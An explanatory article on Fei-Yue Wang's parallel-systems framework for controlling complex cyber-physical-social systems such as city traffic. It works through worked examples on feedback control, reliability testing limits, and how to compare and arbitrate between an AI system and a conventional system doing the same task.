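# Fei-Yue Wang's Parallel Systems and the Pairing of AI with Conventional Systems on the Same Task

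## The problem Wang set out to solve

Parallel systems is a framework for managing systems too complicated to control in the ordinary way, such as a city's traffic or a large chemical plant. Fei-Yue Wang, a control engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, introduced it in 2004. Engineers build a software counterpart, the *artificial system*, and run it beside the real one, the *actual system*, which includes the people in it. The two exchange information, and the engineers use the differences between them to improve both. Wang calls the whole arrangement a *parallel system*.

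The arrangement also suggests a way to make AI more reliable. An AI system and a *conventional system* (hand-designed software, a classical controller or an established human procedure) would receive the same inputs, and each would produce a full answer to the same task. Software would compare the answers, and each system would help correct the other. This *same-task pair* is an interpretation of Wang's idea and differs from it in one large respect. Wang's artificial system mostly models the actual one, whereas both members of the pair do the actual job.

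The framework itself grew out of a difficulty in control engineering.

### Feedback control and the model behind it

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and corrects any difference. In a toilet cistern, the float measures the water level, and the valve lets in water until the level reaches the set height. Wang (2016), in *Control 5.0*, an editorial on the past and future of the field, starts the history of control with such float regulators in ancient water clocks. The centrifugal governor, which held steam engines at a steady speed, came much later. Theory followed in 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell analysed the stability of James Watt's governor, and in 1877 Edward Routh found a general test for stability.

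Engineers needed the theory because a correction can make matters worse. Suppose a controller checks the level of a tank once a minute. The target is r, the measured level is h, and the error is e = r − h. The controller adds or drains water in proportion to the error, u = K·e, and each unit of water changes the level by b. One minute later the error is

e′ = (1 − bK)·e

An engineer who believes that b = 1 will pick K = 1, expecting the error to vanish in one step. If b is really 0.5, the error halves every minute, which is slow but harmless. If b is 2.5, the error is multiplied by −1.5 every minute. A tank that starts 10 cm too low is then 15 cm too high, then 22.5 cm too low, and soon it overflows.

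So feedback can work with a wrong model, here as long as bK stays between 0 and 2, but someone with no idea of b has no basis for choosing K. Real plants have delays and many interacting variables, and their models run to whole sets of differential equations, but choosing a controller still requires some knowledge of the model. Adaptive control relaxes this requirement somewhat by re-estimating b while the controller runs, using the gap between the predicted and measured responses. Wang's *Parallel Control* (2013) presents his method as the natural extension of feedback control, and of adaptive control in particular, to complex systems.

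### When the plant contains people

Drivers change their behaviour in response to a traffic forecast, whereas a forecast of the level in a tank has no effect on the tank. Suppose a city announces the share x of drivers that it expects on a bypass, and the share who then take the bypass is f(x) = 0.9 − x. If the city announces 20%, drivers expect a quiet road and 70% turn up. The only announcement that comes true is 45%. To find that figure, the city has to know f, which will change once drivers learn to second-guess the announcements. People also adapt to rules. If a city bars half of all cars from the centre each day, alternating by number plate, some households will buy a second car with the other kind of plate.

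Wang calls systems like this "Mertonian", after the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. The standard example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. A "Newtonian" system obeys a few general laws, and a few measurements are enough to predict its behavior. In a Mertonian system, on Wang's account, engineers have a great deal of data but can draw only small, local regularities from it. They can find associations, but causality is "a luxury that is no longer attainable" with limited resources.

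The analogy is loose because nothing in Merton lets us calculate the number of cars on a bypass the way Newton's second law lets us calculate an acceleration. People's behaviour can still be modelled, and traffic engineers routinely compute equilibria like the 45% above, in which no driver gains by switching routes. But those computations rest on assumptions about what drivers know and want, and the assumptions go out of date, so that part of Wang's point holds even without the label.

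The other obstacle is that these systems are hard to experiment on. With a tank, an engineer who doesn't know b can open the valve a little and watch what happens. In *Parallel intelligence in three decades*, a review from Wang's own group, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that engineers can neither fully control actual systems nor repeat them. Nobody can replay last Tuesday's rush hour with different signal timings, and nobody will stage a failed stadium evacuation to measure it. A chemical plant that runs continuously for months is a little easier to experiment on, but trying unfamiliar settings there puts production and people at risk, and the operators are part of the system too.

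Wang and colleagues call a combination of computers, machines and people a *cyber-physical-social system*, and they call the difference between such a system and any model of it the "modelling gap". The gap widens as the system's boundary expands to include more human behaviour. Transport is the usual example. In *Parallel Control and Management for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang (2010) offers his method specifically for systems with both engineering and social complexity.

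As a remedy, Wang proposed experimenting on an artificial system and keeping it running beside the actual one. He calls this the ACP approach, for artificial systems, computational experiments and parallel execution. An obvious objection is that a simulated city needs simulated drivers, and so requires the model of drivers that the engineer lacked at the start. Wang's partial answer is to require less of the model. He writes that through four generations of control technology, engineers tried to make their models approximate the plant (the system being controlled) as accurately as possible. In the fifth, he would let the model differ from the plant and serve as a version of reality towards which the plant might move. When the two don't match, the plant may then be the one that has to change. The simulated drivers must still behave roughly like real ones, because a plan that works only with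 unrealistic drivers is of no use on the road.

### Wang's career and the dates of the idea

Wang came to the problem through his work on controlling machines and industrial processes. According to the curriculum vitae in Macau University of Science and Technology's *Fei-Yue Wang*, he took a first degree in chemical engineering in 1982, a master's in mechanics, and a doctorate in computer and systems engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1990. He then taught at the University of Arizona for about two decades and ran a robotics laboratory there. His projects included the control of an oxygen plant for the Moon or Mars (for NASA), robotic digging for wheel loaders (for Caterpillar) and distributed control of underground copper leaching (for BHP Copper). This work was in intelligent control, the branch of control engineering that adds learning, rules or reasoning where fixed equations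 are not enough. *Intelligent control* (Wang and Wei, 2018) traces that branch from learning control to parallel control.

According to the same curriculum vitae, Wang became a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation in 1997, but the institute's staff page lists his first post there as starting in December 1999 (Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2024). According to IEEE SMC (2025), the systems and cybernetics society within the engineering association IEEE, Wang founded the Academy's centre for social computing and parallel management in 2008 and became founding director of a state laboratory for the management and control of complex systems in 2011. IEEE expelled Wang from membership in June 2026 and announced the decision to its members that July.

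Wang and colleagues trace the idea to the 1990s, when Wang began to write about systems that join computing, society and machinery, but the papers that set out parallel systems under that name date from 2004. One, in *Control and Decision*, dealt with the management and control of complex systems, and another with a computational theory of complex social and economic systems. A first application to transport followed the same year, and the 2010 transport paper brought the method to international readers.

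"Parallel intelligence" is Wang's latest name for his approach. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had played more than 30 million games against itself. According to *Researcher proposes parallel Intelligence, a move toward the intelligent future*, a press release the Chinese Association of Automation issued that December, Wang saw this as an example of his own method, which generates a lot of artificial data from a little real data and then extracts from it the specific rules that guide action. The comparison holds only in part. The rules of Go are complete and fixed, so a simulated game is a real game and what the program learns from it applies directly, whereas a simulated rush hour is a guess about a real one. Wang's problem from the start was this difference between model and reality,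 which AlphaGo did not face.

### Three meanings of "parallel"

Engineers use the word "parallel" in three different ways, and the traffic signals of a city with 400 junctions can illustrate all three.

*Parallel computing* splits the task among processors. For example, four processors can each work out the signal timings for 100 junctions, finishing in roughly a quarter of the time one processor would take. If one of them fails, its 100 junctions have no timings.

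In reliability engineering, *parallel redundancy* means duplicating a task. For example, two controllers each work out the signal timings for the same junction, though either would be enough alone. The second controller adds no speed, but it keeps the junction working when the other breaks.

In Wang's sense of "parallel", the city runs a simulation of the same 400 junctions alongside the real network. Engineers use it to try out signal timings that have never been used at a real junction, and they compare the simulated traffic with the traffic in the street. The simulation does not take over any of the real network's work or serve as a backup.

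Chinese readers can distinguish the two meanings of "parallel" more easily, because Wang writes *pingxing* (平行) for his own sense and *bingxing* (并行) for parallel computing. English uses "parallel" for both. Wang describes his method as expansion, because it adds a system, and parallel computing as division, because it divides up a task.

A same-task pair combines these meanings. It duplicates the task, as redundancy does, and takes from Wang the idea that the two sides should learn from their differences. Redundant pumps never need to do this because a broken pump is usually easy to recognise, but two computed answers that disagree may look equally sound.

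### Reliability, and why tests cannot certify an AI component

*Reliability* is the probability that something does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. *Failure probability* is one minus the reliability, so a pump with a reliability of 0.99 over a year has a failure probability of 0.01. *Redundancy* means having more than one way to get the job done. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about an AI system's reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They treat average accuracy on a benchmark as a measure of capability, not reliability.

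How reliable a system needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a U.S. National Academies committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates. Safety standards turn this into safety integrity levels, from 1 (least critical) to 4. The committee suggests traffic lights could need level 1, and the computers that fly an airliner level 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter design rules.

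At the top of that scale, testing takes too long to be practical. Suppose a system fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of other hours. Its chance of surviving n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true hourly failure probability is below p, a tester has to run the system until that chance drops to 5%, which takes about 3/p failure-free hours. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

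This applies to every kind of software, so engineers have never relied on tests alone for conventional flight controls. They write a specification, check the design and the code against it, and use those checks to argue that the software is safe. A machine learning developer trains a network on examples and has no line-by-line specification to check it against, so, as the National Academies committee found, the established safeguards against systematic software faults mostly do not fit.

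The committee gives further reasons for caution. Training only reduces errors on average, and zero error on the training data guarantees nothing about new data. A learned model is untrustworthy on inputs unlike its training data, and existing methods have trouble detecting such inputs. Engineers cannot inspect a large network's internals to find where it will fail. Small deliberate changes to an input can also cause gross mistakes. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, classified a slightly altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

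The committee compares the 5% error that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards allow for in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because newer image models do better than 5%, one figure is errors per image while the other is a rate, and many mislabelled pictures would harm nobody. Still, the figures differ by a factor of fifty million, and the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

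According to Pan and colleagues, test evidence also covers only the exact configuration tested, so a change of model, prompt, tool or workflow requires retesting whatever the change affects. This is a problem for a same-task pair whose members keep correcting each other, because every correction to the AI system is such a change and may restart the count of failure-free hours.

The same arithmetic makes pairing attractive. Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials on average takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for many tasks. Two systems that each pass such a test could together be far more reliable than direct testing could practically show, provided they fail independently and there is a way to tell which answer to trust when they disagree.

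## What Wang's papers describe

Wang developed his method over many years. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel Intelligence and CPSS in 30 Years*, cite a 1994 University of Arizona report in which Wang proposed "shadow systems", a scheme for embedding simulations in intelligent systems. In 2004, besides the two papers on complex systems and on social and economic systems, he published one on experiments inside a computer and another, with Shu-Ming Tang, on an artificial transport system.

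Wang's English-language paper *Toward a Revolution in Transportation Operations* (2008) applied the method to city traffic, and the 2010 transport paper described a whole traffic management system built on it. *Parallel Control* (2013) is his most detailed account of how the artificial and actual systems relate. *Conversational Crowdsensing* (2024), by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues including Wang, traces the definition of a parallel system to the 2004 work and allows for more than one artificial system.

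### What an artificial system contains

In *Social Computing*, a talk to a conference on security informatics, Wang (2008) lists three parts of an artificial system: agents, environments and rules for their interactions. An agent is a simulated individual that makes its own decisions. In a traffic model, the agents are travellers and the environment is the map of roads, homes, shops and offices.

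*Cyber-physical-social System in Intelligent Transportation* (2015), by Xiong, Zhu and colleagues in the state laboratory that Wang directed, describes in detail how to build the simulated population. Each agent has an age, a job, a home, a workplace, a top speed, a minimum safe distance from other cars and a plan for the day. Each entry in the plan records the type of activity, place, start, end, duration and means of travel. The rules cover temperament (fast, medium or slow) and readiness to try a new route. They also cover marriage, birth and death, so that the population changes over the years.

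Another rule decides where an agent goes when it has a choice. Work, school and home stay fixed, but the probability that an agent at place i picks shop j is proportional to

exp(α·D_ij + β·log C_j)

where D_ij is the distance to the shop and C_j is the shop's area. Suppose α is −0.5 per kilometre and β is 1. A shop of 1,000 square metres 2 km away scores 1,000 × e⁻¹, or about 368. A shop of 4,000 square metres 4 km away scores 4,000 × e⁻², or about 541. Roughly 60% of these trips therefore go to the larger, more distant shop. If planners add a third shop to the map, the model redistributes the trips, and the queues at the junctions along the way change as well.

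The traffic in an artificial system results from the agents' decisions. In *Parallel Control* Wang describes calculating a district's traffic from its population, shop locations, working hours and school dismissal times, then using the result as a reference for the real traffic. He gives two reasons for this approach. Traffic authorities did not share their data, and researchers had no money to collect their own. The control systems of the day also acted on traffic that had already happened, so they detected congestion but not its causes.

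In the 2008 talk, Wang already lets the artificial society differ from the real one and considers their behaviour "equivalent" for evaluation and analysis. He calls this a forced compromise and still wants high accuracy wherever engineers can get it. In the 2013 paper, how closely a model must match the real system varies with the kind of system. The model of a simple physical process depends on the process and has to match it, while the model of a complex social system is independent of the real society and represents a goal for it. Systems between these extremes, such as a road junction, need an intermediate kind of model.

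### What a computational experiment varies and measures

Experiments on real social systems are hard to repeat, and Wang adds that they may cost too much, be illegal, or risk other people's interests or lives. He therefore moves the experiment into the artificial system, where an engineer can control, observe and repeat everything. The engineer changes something, such as a signal plan, the number of cars, the weather or a road closure, and measures the resulting flows, queues or waiting times. Wang and colleagues regard each experiment as a separate artificial system with its own goals and control rules, and each result as one path the actual system might take.

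Wang is especially concerned with management rules. Control engineers can check mathematically whether a control algorithm is stable, but companies have no comparable way to check a staff bonus scheme or a shift pattern. Managers usually introduce the rule and find out afterwards how well it works. A computational experiment would let them try it on simulated employees first, which Wang's group set out to do for an ethylene plant.

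Wang borrows three principles from ordinary statistics to design these experiments: replication, blocking and randomisation. Suppose engineers want to know whether 48 seconds of green light would work better at a junction than 40. Replication means simulating, say, 30 mornings under each plan, because a single morning might be unusually quiet. Blocking means testing both plans on the same 30 mornings, with the same cars setting out at the same times, so that differences between mornings cancel out. Randomisation means leaving to chance whatever the engineers haven't fixed, such as which drivers are impatient, so that the engineers' choices don't favour one plan.

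These runs also produce data. Yang and colleagues describe the model's function as changing from analysing a system to generating data about it. In *Steps toward Parallel Intelligence* (2016), Wang, Wang and colleagues propose using this data for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and reward.

Simulating more mornings averages out chance, but it doesn't make the simulated drivers realistic. If they ignore queues that real drivers would avoid, every run repeats the same mistake. In a 2013 review, *计算实验研究方法及应用* ("Computational experiments: research methods and applications"), Cui et al. date the method to Wang's work of 2004 and report that researchers still doubt whether the usual techniques for validating simulation models are effective.

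Wang defends his approach by claiming less for the results. He writes that Newtonian mechanics deals in certainties and quantum mechanics in probabilities, but that a science of complex systems can deal only in possibilities. That position is reasonable, but it limits what the experiments can show. An experiment on an artificial city can reveal an unforeseen way for a signal plan to fail, which engineers can then look for in the street. It is much weaker evidence that the plan will succeed, because a plan that works in one possible city may not work in the actual one.

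### What passes between the systems

In parallel execution, the actual system sends measurements to the artificial one so that the simulation starts from current conditions, and the artificial system sends back forecasts and tested plans. Xiong and colleagues describe this exchange as continuous feedback together with refinement and correction of the model. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers also use the differences between the two systems to optimise the system's parameters and modify the control feedback. *The Survey on Multi-Source Data Fusion in Cyber-Physical-Social Systems* (2024) describes a weaving mill where engineers would compare the mill's actual feedback with the artificial results and use the differences to improve the simulated mill.

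Wang distinguishes three ways of running a parallel system, and the amount of exchange differs greatly between them.

| Way of running | Link between the systems | How closely the artificial system must match | Use at a road junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and training | Normally none | Large differences are acceptable | New operators practise on simulated traffic |
| Experiment and evaluation | On and off by turns | Closely enough to judge a plan | Engineers try out a signal plan before drivers meet it |
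| Control and management | Continuous, in real time | As closely as possible | Software compares the simulated queue with the measured one and adjusts the signals |

The traffic management system in Wang's 2010 paper is divided in a similar way. Its TransWorld component contains the artificial traffic, OTSt is for learning and training, DynaCAS is for experiments, and aDAPTS manages and controls real traffic through software agents.

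The last row of the table appears to conflict with Wang's aim of moving the actual system towards the artificial one. In the 2008 talk, the artificial systems used for control try to emulate the real one, and in the 2024 review they are meant to replicate physical behaviour with high accuracy. The two aims are compatible if the artificial system does two jobs in succession. It first copies the street to represent its current state, then simulates a better plan to show what state the street should move towards.

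### One junction, one queue

Take one road leading up to a traffic light that repeats its cycle every 90 seconds. Let y(t) be the number of cars still waiting when the light turns red at the end of cycle t. During the cycle a cars arrive, the light is green for g seconds, and s cars leave in each second of green. As long as some cars remain in the queue,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + a − s·g

The artificial system uses the same equation with its own estimates. A full artificial city would derive the arrivals from thousands of agents, but a single number will do here. It expects 20 arrivals per cycle, and with s = 0.5 and g = 40 it expects 20 cars to leave. The queue was 6 cars at the end of the last cycle, so it predicts ŷ(t) = 6 + 20 − 20 = 6. Detectors in the road count 10. The difference is

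e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t) = 10 − 6 = 4

Suppose that the cause is a rise in arrivals from 20 to 24 per cycle.

One response is to correct the model. The software raises its estimate of the arrivals by half of e, from 20 to 22. At the end of the next cycle it predicts 10 + 22 − 20 = 12 cars, the detectors count 14, and e is 2. The software raises the estimate to 23, predicts 17, and the detectors count 18, so e is 1. The error halves with every cycle, and the artificial system soon closely matches the road. But the queue has grown from 6 cars to 18, because nobody has adjusted the signal.

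The other response is to correct the signal plan. The light must stay green for 48 seconds to clear 24 cars per cycle. Starting from the 10 cars first counted, that holds the queue at 10, and a single cycle with 56 seconds of green would reduce it to 6. The extra seconds come out of the cross street's green time. The shorter wait may also attract drivers from neighbouring roads. If it brings two more cars per cycle, 48 seconds are no longer enough, and the queue grows by two cars every cycle. Wang's agents would be useful here, because simulated drivers who choose their own routes could reveal this effect in an experiment before the city changes the real light.

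The meaning of e depends on what ŷ stands for. If ŷ is a forecast, a difference of 4 is a modelling error, and the software should correct the model. If ŷ is the queue that the engineers want, the same difference is a control error, and they should correct the signal. Wang's aim of moving the actual system towards the artificial one applies when ŷ is a target. If the software treats a poor forecast as a target, it will move the real queue towards the wrong length.

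The same value of e can also have different causes. Suppose instead that arrivals are still 20, but the road beyond the junction is so full that only 16 cars per cycle can get through, however long the light stays green. The queue is again 6 + 20 − 16 = 10, and e is again 4. Software that attributes e to extra arrivals will lengthen the green to 48 seconds. The queue will still rise to 14, and the cross street will lose eight seconds of green for no benefit.

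### Digital twins, reference models and several artificial systems

A *digital twin* is a software copy of a particular object, such as a jet engine, that uses the object's sensor readings to stay up to date with it. Wang and colleagues write that in the control and management mode, the relationship between the actual and artificial systems can count as a digital twin. A twin is therefore the case of Wang's scheme where the artificial system copies the actual one in real time.

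Accounts differ on what separates a parallel system from a digital twin. *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023) draws the line too sharply when it says that a digital twin only describes its object, whereas a parallel system also predicts what will happen and prescribes what to do. Engineers do use twins to forecast, for instance to estimate when an engine part will wear out. Two other differences are more reliable. Wang allows the artificial system to depart from reality on purpose, and he includes people in it. A twin of the junction would contain the light, the detectors and the queue, and Wang's version would add the drivers, some of whom will take another road tomorrow.

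Adaptive control with a reference model comes closer to Wang's idea and is older. The engineer specifies how the plant should respond in a reference model and runs it beside the real plant. The controller adjusts its own settings until the plant follows the model, so here too the real system moves towards the artificial one. In a related method, internal model control, the model predicts the plant's response and the controller acts on the difference between prediction and measurement, much as at the junction.

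Wang acknowledges the debt in *Parallel Control*, where he counts the models in both methods as a kind of artificial system and describes a gradual development. In classical control, the equations match the plant so well that there is no need to run a separate model. In adaptive control, the model becomes a visible part of the design. In parallel control, it becomes independent because nobody can write accurate equations for operators and managers. In the 2008 talk, he also expects methods from model reference control to be very useful in parallel execution.

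Without the drivers, the loop at the junction is familiar control engineering. Wang adds people to the model, uses the same model for training and experiments, and extends the approach from control signals to management rules. He writes that classical methods are enough for simple systems, and he reserves parallel control for complex ones, especially those whose parts act on their own.

Wang also lets one actual system work with several artificial ones, either all at once or in turn. *Parallel Control* lists eight kinds: artificial systems that mirror the actual one, represent an ideal, run trials, rehearse emergencies, optimise, evaluate, train people, or learn. Wang and colleagues also allow several actual systems to share one artificial system, or several of each to interact. Wang traces part of the idea to Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which many worlds exist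 side by side, though the engineering does not depend on it.

At the junction, separate systems would remove the confusion over ŷ. A mirror system would forecast the queue, an ideal system would supply the target, and each would have its own difference from the measured queue. Several systems could also help find the cause of a difference, although rival explanations are not among the eight kinds on Wang's list. One artificial system could assume 24 arrivals per cycle, and another could assume 20 arrivals and a blocked exit. Both account for the queue of 10. If the green is then lengthened to 48 seconds, the model with more arrivals predicts 10 cars, and the model with the blocked exit predicts 14. The next count will show which prediction is closer. This identifies the cause only if one of the models includes it. If the real cause is a broken detector, both models are wrong, and the count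 may still seem to confirm one of them.

### How much of the same-task pair is in Wang

A same-task pair has four features: its two systems are independent equals, they do the same task, a comparator checks their outputs against each other, and they improve each other while exchanging roles. Wang's writings support these features to very different degrees.

Comparison is the feature that Wang's papers support most clearly. In the 2008 talk, Wang explains how parallel execution works with a list of activities that starts with "comparing." The 2024 review and the weaving example both use the differences that comparison finds. But Wang compares a simulated queue with a measured one. Unless a detector is faulty, the measured queue is the number of cars in the road, so when the two figures differ, the engineer knows the measured one is right. In a same-task pair, both outputs are proposed answers.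 If a conventional controller gives 40 seconds of green and an AI controller gives 48, no measurement at that moment can show which is right. A same-task pair therefore needs an arbitration rule, which Wang's loop can do without.

Wang does not describe the actual and artificial systems performing the same task. The actual system moves cars through a junction, while the artificial system forecasts their movement, rehearses emergencies or trains staff. He comes closest with the control and management mode, in which the artificial system imitates the actual one in real time. Even then, the artificial system produces a picture of the traffic, and the signal needs only one plan. Wang and colleagues write that human and machine intelligence will "think in parallel" and work together towards a shared objective, but people can share an objective while doing different work, as a pilot and an air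 traffic controller do.

The later work on industry goes further in that direction. Zhu and colleagues divide the workforce that gathers data for industry into roughly 80% digital workers, 15% robots and 5% humans. Software and robots normally do the work alone. If something goes wrong, people join in remotely, and if that fails, experts go to the site. This is a division of labour with a procedure for calling in help, whereas in a same-task pair both members would work out a full answer to every case, including routine ones.

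Wang also separates the actual from the artificial, rather than AI from conventional systems, and either side may contain AI. Xiong and colleagues expect AI methods to be critical to the success of the approach, but as tools within it. A traffic department could build a parallel system in Wang's sense without any machine learning, or one in which AI runs both the real signals and the simulated ones. An engineer could also put a same-task pair inside a parallel system by having a conventional controller and an AI controller each propose a plan for the real light, then testing both plans in the artificial city. That combination extends Wang's idea, as does the requirement that both members do the same task.

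Independence and equality are harder to judge, because Wang uses similar words for something else. He calls the artificial society "independent" of the real one, meaning that it doesn't have to match it. He adds that, given enough data, an artificial society could develop in ways its designers did not specify. He calls the behaviour of the two "equivalent", meaning that either is good enough for analysis. He also expects cyberspace to make up exactly half of the world that people live in, and compares its role in solving complex problems to that of imaginary numbers, which are needed to solve equations such as x² + 1 = 0.

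The paired systems in these papers are not independent in the reliability-engineering sense, where a failure of one makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. Wang's method tends to remove that independence because the artificial system takes its data from the actual one. A broken detector that reports an empty road would give the same false reading to the simulation and the real controller. In the control mode, engineers keep adjusting the simulation until it agrees with the street, which makes agreement between the two a weaker cross-check. The systems don't have equal authority either. In *Parallel Control* the artificial system leads in training, and Wang usually wants the actual system to follow it in control also. A pair of independent systems with equal authority, each able to overrule or correct the other, is therefore an extension of Wang's idea.

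The papers do describe mutual improvement. Xiong and colleagues write that the stepwise interaction between a physical and social system and its software counterpart "helps improve each other". Wang wrote in 2013 that the two systems should learn from each other in real time when they are used for control, and that they should move toward each other, although the actual system usually moves more. Improvement went both ways at the junction, where the measured queue improved the estimate of arrivals and the artificial system led to a better signal plan.

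In a same-task pair, the AI system might choose the action while the conventional system judges it, and at another time the two might swap roles. Wang's three ways of running a parallel system do shift the emphasis, from the artificial system in training to computational experiments in evaluation and to parallel execution in control. But engineers make that shift based on what they want to use the system for, not on which system has been performing better, and the simulated city never swaps roles with the real one.

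Other papers from Wang's circle include critics, but their roles are fixed. Xiong and colleagues use one module to choose control actions and another to judge them. Zhu and colleagues assign AI agents to roles such as designer, worker and critic. The critic evaluates the worker's results and reports to the designer, which improves the task. People in their scheme may hold several roles at once, for example by both requesting and collecting data, but the AI critic and the AI worker don't trade roles. Having an AI system and a conventional one regularly swap the roles of worker and critic is therefore also an extension of Wang's idea.

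## Comparing two outputs and choosing one

When the two systems in a same-task pair give different answers, the comparator can detect the difference but can't identify which answer is right. The arbitration rule determines what happens next.

### One case, from camera to signal

Suppose a traffic light may turn green for cars only if the pedestrian crossing is empty. A camera photographs the crossing once per 90-second cycle. The conventional system compares the picture with a stored picture of the empty crossing and outputs "occupied" if more than a set number of pixels have changed. The AI system is a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures. Each system works out a complete answer, "clear" or "occupied", without access to the other's. If the comparator finds that the answers match, the light follows them. Otherwise, the arbitration rule applies, for example by keeping the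 cars on red for another cycle.

Both systems need a picture of the same crossing at the same moment, which can come from one camera or two. With one camera, any disagreement must come from the systems themselves, which makes it easier to trace, but a dirty lens gives both of them the same bad picture. A second camera protects against that but causes some extra disagreements, because a pedestrian at the kerb may be in only one frame.

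The systems may also take different amounts of time, so the software needs a deadline and a policy for missing answers. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015), a short mathematical study of ways to combine several programs' outputs, describes a rule that ignores programs that have visibly failed and uses the rest if they agree. If one system in a pair fails, this rule accepts the other's answer unchecked. For a safety function, engineers may prefer to treat a missing answer as a disagreement.

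### When two outputs count as the same

Yes/no answers are easy to compare, but two wrong ones always match. If the systems were instead reading a digit on a number plate, and each picked its wrong digits at random, they would make the same mistake in only one joint failure out of nine, and the comparator would catch the other eight.

Two controllers that output numbers will almost never output exactly the same one, so the comparator needs a tolerance band. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, define one for a simulated airliner's autopilot with three sensors for each quantity. If all three readings lie within a threshold ε of one another, the software outputs their average. If only one pair lies within ε, it outputs the midpoint of that pair. With ε = 1 and readings of 10.0, 10.4 and 17.0, the output is 10.2.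 If no two readings lie within ε, the software outputs the average of all three, including any faulty ones.

The published formula gives no output for readings of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6, where the middle reading is within ε of both others but those two differ by more than ε. A programmer would have to add an output for this case. The problem arises with any tolerance band, because two numbers can both be close to a third without being close to each other.

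The width of the band is a compromise between avoiding false alarms from ordinary noise and catching slow faults. One of the simulated faults is a vertical speed sensor that drifts by 0.0025 metres per second every second. A comparator with a band of 0.125 metres per second, the error the autopilot's requirements allow around the commanded speed, would miss this drift for the first 50 seconds.

Engineers add a time window to keep brief spikes from counting. *Generating Property-Directed Potential Invariants By Backward Analysis* (2013) describes flight computers with three channels that check one another, where a fault is confirmed only after it has lasted for enough consecutive time steps. Suppose noise pushes the difference outside the band in 5% of steps, independently. Requiring three such steps in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm at any given moment to 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. It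 also adds a delay of about 0.03 seconds for a controller that runs 100 times a second, and four and a half minutes for one that sets a traffic light every 90 seconds. The flight computers also have a limit on waiting, since with up to two faults, the actuator that moves the control surface must never stay idle for more than a set number of steps.

Controllers with memory need more care. A PID controller, the usual kind in industry, responds to the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. If only the AI system's output reaches the plant, the PID controller's corrections have no effect, its sum of past errors may keep growing, and its output drifts away from the AI system's even though nothing is broken. Engineers can prevent this by feeding both controllers the action that was actually applied.

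Two different green times can also clear a road equally well. If 18 cars arrive per cycle and one leaves every two seconds of green, 36 seconds are enough to clear them. If one controller gives 40 seconds and the other 48, both clear the road, and they differ only in how much time they take from the cross street.

It is much harder to tell whether two outputs agree when they are free text. "Close lane 1" and "shut the left-hand lane" may be the same instruction, while "close lane 1 until six" and "close lane 1 from six" differ by one word and mean the opposite. Engineers can require both systems to fill in fixed fields, such as lane, action, start and end, and compare those. If the outputs are computer programs, engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Otherwise a person or another language model has to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, and may get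 it wrong.

Sometimes it is better to check each output separately than to compare them. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) contrasts voting, which assumes a single correct output, with an acceptance test, which lets different correct outputs pass. But each application needs its own test, which must itself be free of faults.

### What a disagreement should trigger

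Suppose that the AI system is wrong about the crossing in 1% of cases and the conventional system in 2%, independently. Out of 10,000 cases, on average:

- both are right in 9,702;
- only the AI system is wrong in 98;
- only the conventional system is wrong in 198;
- both are wrong in 2.

The two systems disagree in 98 + 198 = 296 cases, or 2.96%, and are both wrong in 0.02%. The table gives the results of several rules for the 296 disagreements, assuming that any extra judge also errs independently.

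| Rule when the answers differ | Wrong answers acted on, per 10,000 | Interruptions, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI system | 100 | 0 |
| Follow the conventional system | 200 | 0 |
| Stop | 2 | 296 |
| Ask a person who is right 90% of the time | 32 | 296 |
| Add a third system that is wrong 2% of the time, and vote | 8 | 0 |

Always following the AI system leaves 98 + 2 = 100 errors, as many as it makes alone, so the comparison gains nothing. Stopping on every disagreement leaves 2 errors. The comparator finds the same 296 differences in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from how the disagreements are handled.

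At one decision every 90 seconds, stopping would cut the crossing's wrong answers from about ten a day to one every five days, but the cars would wait an extra cycle 28 times a day. The AI system was right in 198 of the 296 stops, so about two thirds of the stops are unnecessary. Stopping is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a stop (296 ÷ 98), as a green light with a pedestrian on the crossing clearly does.

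At the crossing, stopping means giving cars a green light only if both systems output "clear". Boiten compares this kind of rule to a doctoral thesis that passes only if every examiner agrees. The rule works because red is a safe state, which an aircraft in flight does not have. In practice, stops also come in clusters. If a shadow falls across the crossing for an hour, the conventional system may output "occupied" the whole time, and cars will not get a green light during that hour unless someone steps in.

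If a person decides the 296 cases where the two systems disagree and is wrong in a fraction r of them, 2 + 296r errors remain. The AI system is right in about 67% of disagreements, so a person who does worse than that makes the pair less accurate than the AI system alone. A person who always accepts the AI system's answer brings the total back to 100 errors.

A third system does the same job automatically, and the same formula applies. Even one that is wrong in 10% of cases would cut the errors from 100 to about 32. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Chen and Avizienis, who proposed that independent teams write several programs from the same specification and that software take the majority output. In Boiten's example, three systems that are each wrong 10% of the time give a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time, which is the probability that all three fail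 (0.1³) plus the probability that exactly two do (3 × 0.1² × 0.9).

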